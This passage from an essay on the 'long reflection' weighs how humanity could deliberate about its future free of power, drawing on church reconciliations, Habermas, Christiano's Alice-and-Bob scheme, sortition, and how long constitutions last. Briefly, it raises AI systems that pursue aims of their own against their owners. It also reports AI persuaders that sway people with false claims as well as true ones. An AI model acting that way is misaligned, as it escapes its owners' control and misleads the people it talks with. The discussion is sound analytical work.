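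Emperors had less influence over the beliefs of people they did not rule. Missionaries had converted many of the Goths while the emperors Constantius and Valens favoured a rival to the Nicene creed, and the Goths kept that rival creed after emperors in Constantinople had adopted the Nicene one. The Visigoths who ruled Spain held to it for another two centuries. They officially adopted the Nicene creed in 589, two years after their king did.

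Christians also disagreed about how Christ could be both divine and human. In 451 the emperor Marcian called a council at Chalcedon, where bishops declared that Christ is one person in two natures. Many Christians in Egypt and Syria rejected this because they thought it divided him in two. Later emperors tried vague formulas, new compromises, exile and violence, but none of these methods restored unity. After Arab armies conquered Egypt and Syria in the seventh century, the emperors could no longer try to impose an agreement there, and the churches remained divided.

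Modern church leaders have resolved some of these disputes in writing. In 1973 Pope Paul VI and the head of the Coptic Church, which had rejected Chalcedon, signed a common statement about Christ. In 1994 Pope John Paul II and Patriarch Dinkha IV signed another. Dinkha led the Assyrian Church of the East, which had split from the Roman Empire's churches over a council held twenty years before Chalcedon. The two leaders said that the old divisions came largely from misunderstandings. Each side also accepted the other's title for Mary, "Mother of God" for Catholics and "Mother of Christ" for Assyrians, as an expression of the same faith.

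In 1999 Catholic and Lutheran representatives signed a declaration on justification, the question of how God accepts sinners, which had been central to the Reformation. They stated that they both believed people are saved by God's grace and not by their own merit. Each side kept its own way of explaining this, and they agreed that the sixteenth-century condemnations did not apply to what the declaration taught. More than a hundred German Protestant theologians had objected in advance that it hid real differences.

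An earlier attempt suggests how much the political stakes mattered. In 1541 Catholic and Protestant theologians met at Regensburg, in Germany, and agreed on a text about justification, but Luther distrusted it and Rome would not accept it. The talks then failed on other subjects, including the authority of the church. A religious settlement at that time would have affected who owned monastic lands, who appointed bishops and how much power the emperor had over German princes, but by 1999 no prince's lands depended on the answer.

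Having little power at stake was clearly not enough for the churches to agree freely, though the failure at Regensburg fits the idea that it was necessary. The Assyrian church had lived for most of its history under Persian and then Muslim rulers, so for well over a thousand years its doctrine made little difference to power in Rome, yet the two churches did not sign such a declaration until 1994. Scholarship also helped. In the 1890s missionaries came across a lost work by Nestorius, the bishop whose condemnation had led to the original split, and many historians who read it doubted that he had taught the heresy his enemies described.

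These agreements also required less of people than the long reflection would. Most of the signatories concluded that two old formulas were compatible and did not abandon either. That is closer to Dryzek and Niemeyer's meta-consensus than to one side's conversion. The churches have moved much less where a decision would still change who holds authority. Catholics and Lutherans still disagree about the powers of the pope and whether women can be priests, and their churches do not yet fully recognise each other's clergy.

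## Could deliberation be protected from existing power?

Catholics and Lutherans agreed about the doctrine of justification only after princes' lands no longer depended on the answer. The stakes of a long reflection would not fall similarly, because its conclusion would decide what humanity does with everything it can reach. People who want the better arguments to win would have to protect the discussion while wealth and force still matter.

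### Habermas's conditions

Jürgen Habermas, whose name Google DeepMind borrowed for its mediating system, described what a discussion free of power would be like. He called it the ideal speech situation, and it has three main rules:

1. Everyone who can speak and act may take part.
2. Everyone may question any claim, put forward any claim, and express any attitude, wish or need.
3. No pressure, whether from other people or from within the speaker's own mind, may stop anyone from using these rights.

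Participants must also want nothing except a reasoned agreement. Habermas (1998) writes in *Communicative Ethics* that only "the unforced force of the better argument" would then lead them to say yes or no. He did not expect any real discussion to meet these conditions fully. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* presents them as a counterfactual standard for judging how far a real agreement deserves trust.

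Existing inequalities break all three rules. The first rule would fail even if nobody used force, because there is too little time. If 10 billion people spoke in turn for one minute each, they would need about 19,000 years, nearly twice as long as the reflection MacAskill once imagined. Someone has to decide who gets a hearing, and rich people can buy attention that poor people can't. Animals and people not yet born cannot speak at all.

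People whose jobs depend on not questioning a claim gain little from the right to question it, like the scholars in the imaginary history where industries paid for the schools. Pressure is hardest to detect when it comes from a person's own beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of women who are taught, falsely, that nature requires the kind of marriage that puts them at a disadvantage. A woman who believes this could attend every meeting, speak as long as anyone else, and sincerely defend the arrangement that harms her. Evidence about how other societies live might help her, but equal speaking time would not.

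Habermas holds that a moral rule is valid only if everyone it affects could be convinced by reasons to accept it in a discussion of this kind. He contrasts this with a contract, which each party signs for its own advantage. Inequality makes the two hard to tell apart, since a weak party has good reason to accept poor terms and call them fair.

Even in good conditions, he expects less agreement than Ord's proposal may need. He thinks people in a modern society will fail to agree on a shared idea of the good life, and can hope to agree only on rules that are equally in everyone's interest. They might then agree on a fair way to divide the galaxies, but not on whether to fill them with art or with bliss. He also admits that people may know what is right and still not do it, so something else would have to make them keep an agreement.

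### Alice and Bob

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what their users want, has a more modest aim. He accepts that people will keep competing and asks how they could prevent that competition from changing their conclusions. In his example, Alice and Bob disagree about what to do with the future and want time to think.

Christiano uses "deliberation" to mean people working out what they want, learning about the world, talking to each other and resolving their disagreements. He uses "competition" to mean activities like making money, running political campaigns, buying advertisements and fighting wars. He fears that competition turns people into the kind of people who tend to win, and leads them to adopt the ideas that spread most easily. If Alice has to spend thirty years defeating Bob before she can deliberate, she may no longer care about the same things when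 she starts.

Alice and Bob could agree to pause the competition. But they would have to stop fighting and also halt any economic development that might give either of them an advantage later. Otherwise, if Bob's economy grew during the pause, he would come out of it stronger. Christiano does not dismiss such a pause, but he calls it a tall order and looks for something that could work sooner.

His alternative is decoupling, which separates deliberation from competition. Alice and Bob each have an AI system that competes for them, making money, fighting if necessary and keeping its owner safe, while they think at their own pace. When Alice knows what she wants, she tells her system how to use the wealth and influence it has gathered. The scheme depends on each system remaining loyal. If Alice can compete only by empowering a system with aims of its own, she may eventually have to compete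 against it.

Decoupling would protect Alice's conclusions, but it would not keep her and Bob equally powerful. Suppose they start with the same wealth, and hers grows by 5 per cent a year while his grows by 4 per cent. After a century she has 2.6 times as much as he does, and after five centuries about 120 times as much. Both may have thought freely and well, but she would then direct more than 99 per cent of their combined wealth according to her values. Someone who began with nothing would be completely free to reflect but would have almost no say in what happens.

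Christiano's timescale is also much shorter than Ord's. He said he had imagined people thinking for ten years or more, perhaps a generation, before settling space, and that even this might be unrealistic. His best guess was that people would first make quick agreements so that those who wanted to think slowly would not lose too much by doing so.

### How the competition gets back in

Christiano admits that Alice and Bob can't deliberate well without influencing each other. Bob knows things Alice doesn't, and she may not appreciate a view until she hears it from someone who believes it. But Bob has a motive to leave out awkward facts and play on her fears. If each expects the other to become a better manipulator, both have reason to enhance their own minds faster than they would like. Christiano does not think there is a clean solution. Alice and Bob might forbid certain kinds of manipulation,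 or think separately for a long time before they meet again.

A shift in power during the talks could also remove the reason to compromise. At the start, neither Alice nor her rival knows who will end up with more influence, so both would gain by promising to treat the loser well. Suppose they are competing for 100 galaxies, and each person's satisfaction equals the square root of the number they receive. Both should prefer an equal split, which gives each of them about 7.1, to an even chance of taking everything, which is worth only 5. But if they talk slowly while their machines compete quickly, Alice may win before they have signed anything. She would then have no selfish reason to share, since keeping all the galaxies gives her a satisfaction of 10.

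They could rush to an agreement, but it might be a bad one. Christiano suggests that they could instead agree early on something small, such as not looking at who won the competition until they have made a fuller bargain. He also considers letting the winner run a very detailed simulation of what the loser would have chosen after winning, so that Alice could not be sure whether she had really won or was part of Bob's simulation. He describes such ideas as weird. Even the simpler one requires Alice not to look at her own bank balance for years, and someone has to enforce that.

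Every version of the scheme also favours some people over others. Limits on advertising would hurt people with money, and limits on shouting would hurt people whose views are more persuasive when shouted. A pause would make armies and AI systems less valuable to those who own the best ones. People who only want something from Earth to spread across the universe may prefer no protection, because open competition already encourages that expansion. All these groups could use their advantages to block the scheme before it begins.

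### Does good thinking need competition?

Christiano also worries that protecting communities from competition would remove something that sometimes corrects mistakes. Bob's community might reason so badly that it reaches absurd conclusions about what to do with its share of the universe. At present, communities with more accurate beliefs would tend to overtake it. If its wealth were protected, it could go on making the same mistake indefinitely.

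Wei Dai asks whether people learned to deliberate as well as they do only because competition rewarded it. On his account, modern habits of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely by conquest, or because other countries adopted them to avoid being conquered and to become equally rich. People also display beliefs to impress one another, so without outside pressure to correct them, standards of reasoning might change as fashions in clothes do. He adds that new technologies such as cable news and social media can have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

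China's imperial examinations offer some evidence that competition between states can force changes that internal debate does not. Although people within China had argued about the examinations for centuries, the government abolished them only after a series of defeats by foreign powers. The defeats showed that China needed engineers and modern officers, but had little bearing on whether Confucius was right about how to live. A state needs accurate beliefs about supplies and weapons to win a war, but it can win without good values. The Qin, who burned books, had also come to power through competition between states.

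Christiano replied that he saw little evidence for widespread and permanent backsliding. Wei Dai, who had already described his fear of another Cultural Revolution, agreed that direct evidence was hard to find, since nobody can observe the far future. He pointed instead to what he considered severe decline already under way. For example, he could not talk some friends out of believing that the 2020 American election had been stolen. Christiano also noted that many of the worst cases seem to have depended on insecure property and threats of violence. If so, people who felt safe might reason better than we would expect from history.

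They also estimated how much of the future's potential value humanity will lose by deliberating badly:

| | Estimated loss | Would competition help? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, "easy" failures that the wisest people alive could avoid | About 10% | It might prevent up to half |
| Christiano, "hard" failures | A further 10% | Mostly not |
| Wei Dai, all failures | Over 50% | He gave no figure, but fears that little else keeps reasoning sound |

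These are guesses from an online exchange, and neither man derived them from data. On Christiano's numbers, competition would save about 5 per cent of the future's value, so decoupling deliberation from competition is worthwhile if competition would do more damage than that. If Wei Dai is right, people who gain the freedom to think may waste most of what they could have achieved. Of the easy failures, Christiano worries most that people will use AI to commit themselves permanently to a poor view. He would consider forbidding some binding commitments, to give people time to recover from a mistake without bringing back competition.

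A critic of the long reflection argues that if a society halted growth and stayed on Earth for centuries, its thinking would lose touch with reality. A tribe with false beliefs about animals goes hungry, and a firm that misunderstands its customers loses money. Engineers succeed by following evidence and admitting mistakes, and moral philosophers can use the same habits, even though engineering doesn't reveal moral truths. In an economy that never grows, the critic adds, people can get richer only at someone else's expense, so they would put more effort into politics, and moral arguments would become a useful way to claim a larger share.

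The critic cites Japan, which severely restricted contact with foreigners from the 1630s to the 1850s and, the critic believes, made no great advance in that time. That judgment is too harsh. Seki Takakazu developed determinants, a basic tool of algebra, at about the same time as Leibniz did in Europe. In 1804 the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū operated on a patient under general anaesthetic, four decades before surgeons in Boston demonstrated ether. Japan did fall behind in weapons and industry, but intellectual life can continue for a long time with little foreign competition, especially when people still have patients to cure and problems to solve.

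The critic would let reflection, growth and the settlement of space go on together. That would keep people in contact with practical problems, but it would also allow the irreversible steps the long reflection is meant to postpone. Christiano suggests a middle course, in which states stop fighting but still compete to be good places to live. Migration between them provides some evidence of which are better, though it can mislead, since a country may be pleasant only by exploiting its neighbours. MacAskill has considered a limit on population to stop one country dominating the rest, but this evidence would be lost if the limit prevented people from moving to the country they prefer.

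### Machines that out-persuade experts

Christiano treated persuasion as an unsolved problem before anyone had shown that machines were better at it than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the two in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

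The human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard. The best could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals in advance and were paid for about eight hours of research each.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
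| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They improved slightly, but too little to rule out chance. No individual in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI systems' average.

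Hackenburg and colleagues trace most of the AI systems' advantage to speed. The systems wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the systems to roughly human length and speed, their checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and they did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing which persuaders had made false claims.

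In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were paid volunteers reading messages from strangers, so a friend or a trusted teacher might be much more persuasive than the canvassers. The proposals also concerned public policy, not people's deepest values.

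These results widen the gap in Christiano's scheme. Alice's AI can guard her property without influencing her beliefs, but she can't learn from Bob without reading what he sends her, and his AI may have written it. If false claims persuade about as well as true ones, Bob could persuade her with a bad argument. The effect of a single conversation may wear off, but a faction with enough money could arrange one every week, and nobody has yet tested whether such effects build up. The machines' lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue, and nearly everyone would begin a long reflection knowing little about many of its questions.

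The most obvious remedy is for Alice and Bob to agree that neither will send messages faster than a person can write. The machines might then lose their advantage, but they would still argue as well as champion debaters, and true claims would still be no more persuasive than false ones. Alice could also ask her own AI to check what Bob tells her, which would help if the AI is accurate and she can trust it.

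Equal access to these systems would not be enough either. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the systems can decide which positions they argue for. If Alice and Bob both rent from a company that trains its systems never to argue that animals matter, neither will hear that case made well. On the other hand, cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents, and accurate information could leave people wiser. The outcome depends largely on who controls the systems and whether anyone checks what they write.

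### Choosing people by lot

If factions can capture a debate among billions of people, a smaller group might be easier to protect. Choosing its members at random, as ancient Athens chose its council, prevents people from buying seats or campaigning for them. Random selection works best when the group is large. If 40 per cent of the public supports a faction, the chance that it gets a majority in a randomly drawn assembly of 500 is less than one in 100,000. With 45 per cent support, the chance rises to about one in 90. If a new assembly were drawn every year, this faction would control one about once a century, which is often enough to matter if a single assembly can make a permanent decision. Requiring two separately drawn assemblies to agree would reduce the faction's chance of controlling the decision to about one in 8,000.

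Even when the members of an assembly are chosen at random, someone has to run the selection. In 2016 the Irish parliament created a Citizens' Assembly of 99 people and a judge. The assembly's recommendations led to the 2018 referendum that ended the country's constitutional ban on abortion. A polling company recruited the members, and in 2018 officials discovered that one of its recruiters had picked seven of them through personal contacts. Parliament decided which subjects the assembly would discuss, and voters made the final decision.

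Leaders who keep the final say can ignore what they dislike. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a French climate assembly "without filter". Its 150 members produced 149 proposals, but he immediately rejected three, and his government later weakened others.

A permanent assembly would need the same safeguards as a Deliberative Poll. Factions wouldn't know whom to bribe or persuade before the draw, but afterwards they would need to win over only 251 people, perhaps with a machine that could talk to all of them at once. Short terms and privacy would make this harder.

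A lottery also reproduces the opinions the public already holds. In the imaginary history where industries controlled the schools, an assembly of 500 would include only about ten people who thought animals matter in themselves. Selection by lot protects a decision from people who want to seize it now, but does little to counter the power that shaped the public's beliefs long before the draw.

### Separate communities that compare conclusions

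Christiano's suggestion that Alice and Bob think apart could work for whole societies. Communities with different rulers and little contact would develop their views separately, then meet and compare them. Persuasive machines in one community could not reach people in another. Agreement would also be more informative, because accidents of local politics would be unlikely to explain it. If such accidents separately settled a yes-or-no question in each of ten communities, with either answer equally likely, all ten would agree only about once in 512 cases.

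Common origins would be a more likely cause of agreement. Ten communities founded by people who all grew up eating meat might agree about animals because they inherited the same prejudice, and ten that relied on the same company's AI systems might share those systems' mistakes. The comparison would be useful only if the founders differed from the start in religion, education and economic interests.

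Separating communities also doesn't remove power within each one. The founders choose the first members, and after that most people join by being born there. Whoever governs the community sets the agenda and could raise children never to question the official view. A right to leave would help only if members knew enough about another community to want to go there, and if that community would accept them. But this contact would make the communities less independent, so the organisers would have to accept weaker evidence to protect members.

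Someone would also have to stop one community from attacking another or settling the galaxy while the rest were still thinking. This would require an authority above them all, though perhaps one with fewer powers than the world government Hanson fears. When the communities meet, some may have become hostile or much stronger than others. Christiano suggests they could share detailed records of their history to rebuild trust. But a powerful community could still refuse to change its mind, and the others would have no way to make it listen.

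### Viatopia and a global convention

MacAskill's idea of viatopia avoids choosing between these designs. A viatopia is a society able to steer itself towards a very good future without yet knowing what that future is. In a January 2026 essay for Forethought, he contrasts this idea with two other attitudes. Utopians design a perfect society and try to build it, but later generations have usually found such utopias repellent. Others solve the most urgent problems one at a time, but this gives little guidance on which to solve first when many large problems arrive together.

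MacAskill borrows Rawls's idea of primary goods, the things people want whatever else they want. A society's equivalents might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds that people should keep many futures open, reflect on their values, and discuss them in a way that lets better arguments win. He calls the list provisional and leaves the design to later essays.

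Much of the list shows useful agreement, since Alice and Bob could both want all five goods. But the list does not settle who would belong to the deciding body, what that body would discuss first or who would carry out its decisions. The condition that better arguments should win restates the problem Habermas was trying to solve. MacAskill also wants enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. If the first designers get the arrangements wrong, or tilt them in their own favour, that stability will make them hard to correct.

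His proposal for a global convention, included in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is more concrete. The convention would begin when AI reached certain levels of ability. The United States would pause its most advanced AI development for one month and invite other countries to help draft treaties. The treaties would cover problems that a sudden acceleration of technology might bring, such as new weapons, claims to resources in space, advanced tools of persuasion and the rights of conscious machines.

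The timing is the best part of the plan. In *Idea*, MacAskill (2026) wants to use the brief period before one country becomes irreversibly stronger than the rest. Alice and Bob had the same reason to bargain early. While other countries can still withhold vital equipment or make credible threats, the leader has something to gain by offering them fair terms. One month is far too short to work out what is valuable, but delegates might manage to postpone a few decisions, such as who may claim other star systems, until people have had longer to think.

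The answers to the other questions are less reassuring. A panel of experts would decide when the threshold had been reached, so whoever appointed the panel would influence when the talks began. Countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused their own advanced AI work, but the United States would probably still be "calling the shots", which MacAskill accepts in order to get it to agree. He compares the plan to the founding of the United Nations and says the Americans wrote almost all of the UN charter. He also hopes that delegates would use AI to help them deliberate. All the systems that out-persuaded the debaters and canvassers came from American companies, so delegates from other countries might rely on advice from the host country's companies.

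Enforcement is the weakest part. MacAskill considers the objection that the treaties would mean little if the United States soon had overwhelming power. He replies that the United States might keep its word anyway, or that countries could agree to develop further AI through a joint project, which would give the others some control over the source of that power. Forethought concedes in its summary that it is unclear whether enforcement would work. In another note in the same series, MacAskill and Rose Hadshar consider what would happen if the first project to build AI with general human-level ability became a world government in practice. They argue that a coalition of democracies should run such a project under explicitly temporary rules, and should reassure other countries that they will keep their sovereignty. But a coalition strong enough to govern the world could also extend its temporary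 rules, and the countries outside it would have to trust it not to.

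## What kind of agreement could last for centuries?

A coalition that governed the world under temporary rules might refuse to give them up, but the rules might also collapse within a few years. A long reflection needs two lasting agreements. People would have to keep their promise to postpone irreversible decisions while they think, and later generations would have to keep to the conclusion until it was carried out. Few political arrangements have lasted as long as either agreement would need to.

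### How small the yearly risk must be

If an agreement has the same chance, p, of breaking down each year, its chance of lasting T years is (1 − p)^T. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century but only about a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting 500 years. The table shows how low the yearly risk must be for longer periods.

| Length of time | Yearly risk for an even chance of lasting | Yearly risk for a 90% chance |
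|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.69% | 0.11% |
| 500 years | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 years | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 years | 0.007% | 0.001% |

National constitutions are a useful comparison because their drafters usually mean them to last. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traced 792 constitutions adopted since 1789 and found an average lifespan of 17 years. Of these, 192 were still in force in 2006. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), reports that only half last more than 19 years. *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (The Local, 2014) gives a count by Ginsburg and Melton in which 14 of 900 constitutions had lasted 100 years, although many of the others were too young to have done so.

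If a constitution's risk of ending were the same every year, one with an even chance of lasting 19 years would face an annual risk of about 3.6 per cent. That risk would have to fall by a factor of 26 for an even chance of lasting 500 years, and by a factor of about 500 for an even chance of lasting 10,000.

But the risk is probably not constant. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) includes a passage from the book that says the yearly risk peaks at about 27 in 1,000 around age fifteen and falls to about 20 in 1,000 by age fifty. These figures don't fit the nineteen-year midpoint, since even a constant risk of 27 in 1,000 would leave about 59 per cent of constitutions in force after nineteen years. The fall in risk after age fifteen is therefore easier to trust than the exact numbers.

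An agreement can be far more likely to last if its risk of failing falls over time. If an agreement has lasted fifty years and then faces a constant 2 per cent risk of failing each year, it has about one chance in 9,000 of reaching 500 years. If that risk instead starts at 2 per cent and halves every fifty years, the agreement has about a 24 per cent chance of never failing. Ord's calculation about extinction, in which a shrinking risk lets humanity survive indefinitely, uses the same mathematics.

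Even if the average risk of failure falls with age, age itself may not make agreements stronger. Suppose 90 fragile constitutions each faced a 5 per cent yearly risk of failure and ten sturdy ones each faced 0.1 per cent. The average risk would fall from 4.5 per cent to about 0.4 per cent after a century because most of the survivors would be sturdy, even though no constitution had become safer. A new agreement would face the lower risk only if it were sturdy from the start.

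How long constitutions last also varies by place and period. Elkins and colleagues found an average lifespan of about 10 years in Africa, 12 in Latin America and 32 in Western Europe. Jones, a legal scholar at the University of Liverpool, counted 95 constitutions in Western Europe, the United States and Canada and found an average of 43 years. Worldwide, the average was 21 years up to the First World War and 12 years afterwards, so we can't assume that people are getting better at writing constitutions that last.

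A constitution's lifespan is also an imperfect measure of how long an agreement lasts. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844 while its government, by the researchers' measure, stayed authoritarian. After Chile returned to democracy, it kept the constitution that Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship had introduced in 1980, though with large amendments. A long reflection would need its promises to last, even if the document containing them were replaced.

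### A truce or a shared principle

John Rawls thought people's reasons for keeping an agreement determine how well it survives. In a modus vivendi, each side keeps a truce only while the balance of power makes that worthwhile. In an overlapping consensus, groups with different outlooks accept common principles, each for its own moral reasons. A Christian might defend religious freedom because faith under compulsion is worthless, a Kantian because people must govern their own lives, and a utilitarian because persecution causes misery. In *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) argues that an arrangement based only on individual or group interests depends on a "fortuitous conjunction of contingencies", however skilfully it is designed.

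A shift in power can give one faction a reason to break an agreement that both once preferred to war. Suppose two factions share a prize worth 100 equally. If they fought, the winner would take the whole prize, but each faction would lose 20 in the fighting. With an even chance of winning, each can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from a war, so both prefer to keep the 50 they have. Once one faction's chance of winning rises above 70 per cent, it can expect more than 50 from a war and has a reason to attack. Now suppose both factions believe that breaking the agreement would be wrong, and each would give up 30 to avoid doing so. Even a faction certain to win would then get only 100 − 20 − 30 = 50 from attacking, which is no more than it already has.

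The weaker side in a truce can also offer better terms. If the stronger faction has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it expects 60 from a war and the weaker one expects 0, so both would do better with a new division of 65 to 35. A modus vivendi can therefore survive a shift in power if its terms change to match. That may keep the peace, but it is a poor way to protect the conclusions of a long reflection, because the terms would change with the balance of power, regardless of the arguments.

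Moral support can fade as well. *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation* disputes Rawls's claim that support for an overlapping consensus will hold even when power or personal circumstances change, and argues that such a consensus can't secure the stable support he needs. One difficulty is that each group's support depends on its own beliefs, which can change for reasons unrelated to power. If the Christian in the example came to think that compulsion could save souls, she would lose her reason to support religious freedom even if her church gained no power.

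### Augsburg and Westphalia

The Holy Roman Empire, a union of hundreds of mostly German territories under an elected emperor, made two settlements between Catholics and Protestants who did not expect to agree about doctrine. At Augsburg in 1555, the emperor's brother Ferdinand and the Empire's princes agreed that a prince could choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his territory. Subjects who disagreed with his choice could sell their property and leave.

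The settlement had serious gaps. It did not protect Calvinists, and several princes later became Calvinists. Ferdinand also added a rule, which the Protestants never accepted, that a bishop who ruled a territory had to give it up if he became a Protestant. In 1582 the archbishop of Cologne converted and tried to keep his lands, but Catholic troops drove him out. He was one of the seven princes who elected the emperor, so if he had succeeded, Protestants would have had a majority among them.

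By 1608 the two sides could no longer agree on what the treaty meant, and Protestant princes walked out of the Empire's assembly. A revolt in Bohemia, where Protestants relied on a separate guarantee, began the Thirty Years' War in 1618, ending a peace that had lasted 63 years. As Rawls would expect of a modus vivendi, the emperor imposed his own reading of the treaty once he had the power to do so. In 1629, when Catholic armies were winning, he ordered Protestants to return all the church lands they had taken since 1552.

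At Westphalia in 1648, the negotiators wrote rules that relied less on goodwill:

- They included Calvinists.
- They fixed 1624 as the standard year. With some exceptions, mainly in the emperor's own lands, whichever church had held a building or a right of public worship in that year would keep it.
- A ruler who changed his religion could no longer make his subjects change theirs.
- When the imperial assembly dealt with religion, Catholics and Protestants met separately and had to reach a settlement by negotiation, so neither could outvote the other.
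- In a few mixed cities, such as Augsburg, the two sides shared public offices equally. In Osnabrück, a Catholic bishop and a Protestant one took turns to rule.

The pope condemned the treaty, and neither side gave up its doctrine. The rules still lasted until the Empire ended in 1806 under pressure from Napoleon, though the closure of most church-ruled territories in 1803 had already removed much of what they regulated. The rules also survived large shifts in power. Protestant Prussia grew strong enough to fight Catholic Austria for control of Silesia. In 1697 the ruler of Saxony, which led the Protestant states in the imperial assembly, converted to Catholicism so that he could be king of Poland. His subjects stayed Lutheran, and Saxony kept its leading position.

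Rawls could answer that the truce gradually turned into something better. *John Rawls's Genealogy of Liberalism* quotes his hope that an overlapping consensus would "complete and extend" a movement of thought that began three centuries earlier. In *Political Liberalism* he describes how people may first accept toleration as a truce and later come to value it. Something like this did happen, but slowly. In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg ordered the expulsion of about 20,000 Protestants, and the Catholic Church endorsed religious freedom as a right only in 1965, more than three centuries after Westphalia. So for at least the first half of the settlement's life, self-interest and clear rules were probably the main reasons it held.

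Westphalia is therefore evidence against the claim that only an overlapping consensus can survive a shift in power. It is weaker evidence that a truce can last for the time a long reflection would need. France and Sweden had promised to uphold the treaty, and no religious party in the Empire ever became strong enough to impose its will on the rest. Even if the median lifespan of such settlements were 158 years, and the yearly risk of collapse were constant, only about one in nine would reach 500 years.

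### Who enforces an agreement that nobody stands above?

Courts can enforce a contract between two people, but nobody has the authority to enforce a society's highest agreement. A president who decides to ignore the constitution controls the army, so judges cannot force the president to obey. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that a constitution can survive anyway if it is self-enforcing, meaning that rulers obey it because they expect other people to resist if they don't.

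Elkins and colleagues explain that when a ruler breaks the rules, citizens do best if they all resist and stop him, and worse if they all give in, but the worst result for any one citizen is to resist alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a citizen gets 7 if everyone resists, 2 for submitting, and −8 for resisting alone. If she thinks the others will resist with probability q, then resisting is worth 7q − 8(1 − q), which is more than 2 only if q is above two thirds. Citizens who all hate what the ruler has done may therefore still submit, because each doubts that the others will resist.

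A written rule can help by making clear to everyone in advance what counts as a violation. If citizens recognise the same act as the moment to resist, each can be more confident that the others will join in, and a ruler who foresees this has no reason to break the rule. The rule works only because people expect one another to act on it. A ruler can still divide his opponents by harming one group and rewarding another, so groups must also be willing to defend rights they don't currently need.

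Events in the Palatinate, a territory on the Rhine, suggest how a written rule can have this effect. The negotiators at Westphalia had restored the churches there to their position before the war began in 1618, rather than applying the standard year of 1624. In 1719 the territory's Catholic ruler took the part of Heidelberg's main church that Calvinists had used. Prussia, Hanover and other Protestant states retaliated against Catholic worship in their own lands, and in 1720 he gave it back. Protestant rulers who disagreed about much else could agree that he had broken the treaty. Under the Augsburg settlement, by contrast, the two sides had disputed whether the rule about bishops bound them at all.

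On Weingast's account, self-interest can support an agreement better than Rawls thought. A group that expects to be weak one day has a selfish reason to defend the weak today. But this requires several groups strong enough to make their resistance dangerous for a violator. If a single country or company became overwhelmingly powerful, the others could recognise every violation and still be unable to stop it. An agreement can also be self-enforcing whether or not its rules are good, since people can coordinate just as well to defend a caste system. In a long reflection, self-enforcement would be more useful for keeping the discussion open than for protecting a conclusion.

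### Can one generation bind the next?

For an agreement to last five centuries, about twenty generations would have to keep it, though only the first made it. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson asked whether the later generations would have any duty to keep it. He was the American minister in Paris, where the French Revolution had just begun. He started from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use and enjoy the earth but may not use up what belongs to the next.

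Jefferson argued that a majority of adults can bind their society only while they are still a majority of those alive. From French mortality tables, he calculated that half of the people aged 21 or over at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every constitution and law expires after that time, and that anyone who enforces it for longer uses force without right.

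He also anticipated the objection that later generations can repeal any law they dislike. Repeal would be enough, he wrote, only if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. In practice, people can't all assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery corrupt public bodies. A law that lapses unless people renew it is therefore easier to control than one that stays in force until repealed. This matters even more for a long reflection, in which a faction that benefited from the existing rules might have centuries to make them harder to repeal.

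Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), raised practical objections to constitutions and laws that expire unless renewed. A government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, which he thought useful even in an enlightened society. Regular revision would create factions that might not otherwise exist. If people failed to renew the constitution in time, there might be no government at all. As property laws neared expiry, property would lose value and people would fight over what should replace the laws.

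Madison also objected on principle. He argued that the living inherit roads, buildings and cleared land, so they owe something to the people who made these improvements. A debt that pays for defence against a conqueror benefits people not yet born, so it is fair for them to help repay it. He also argued that people tacitly assent to laws they do not oppose. Without tacit assent, a majority could not bind even the living, because everyone would first have to agree explicitly to majority rule.

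Tacit assent is a weak basis for a moral consensus that its founders want later generations to believe. In the imaginary history where industries paid for the schools, everyone born in the fifth century would assent because they would never have met a serious opponent. Madison thought that society could not work without treating silence as consent, but he did not claim that silence proves a law is right. He also told Jefferson that the principle of limits could still usefully restrain generations that impose unfair burdens on their successors.

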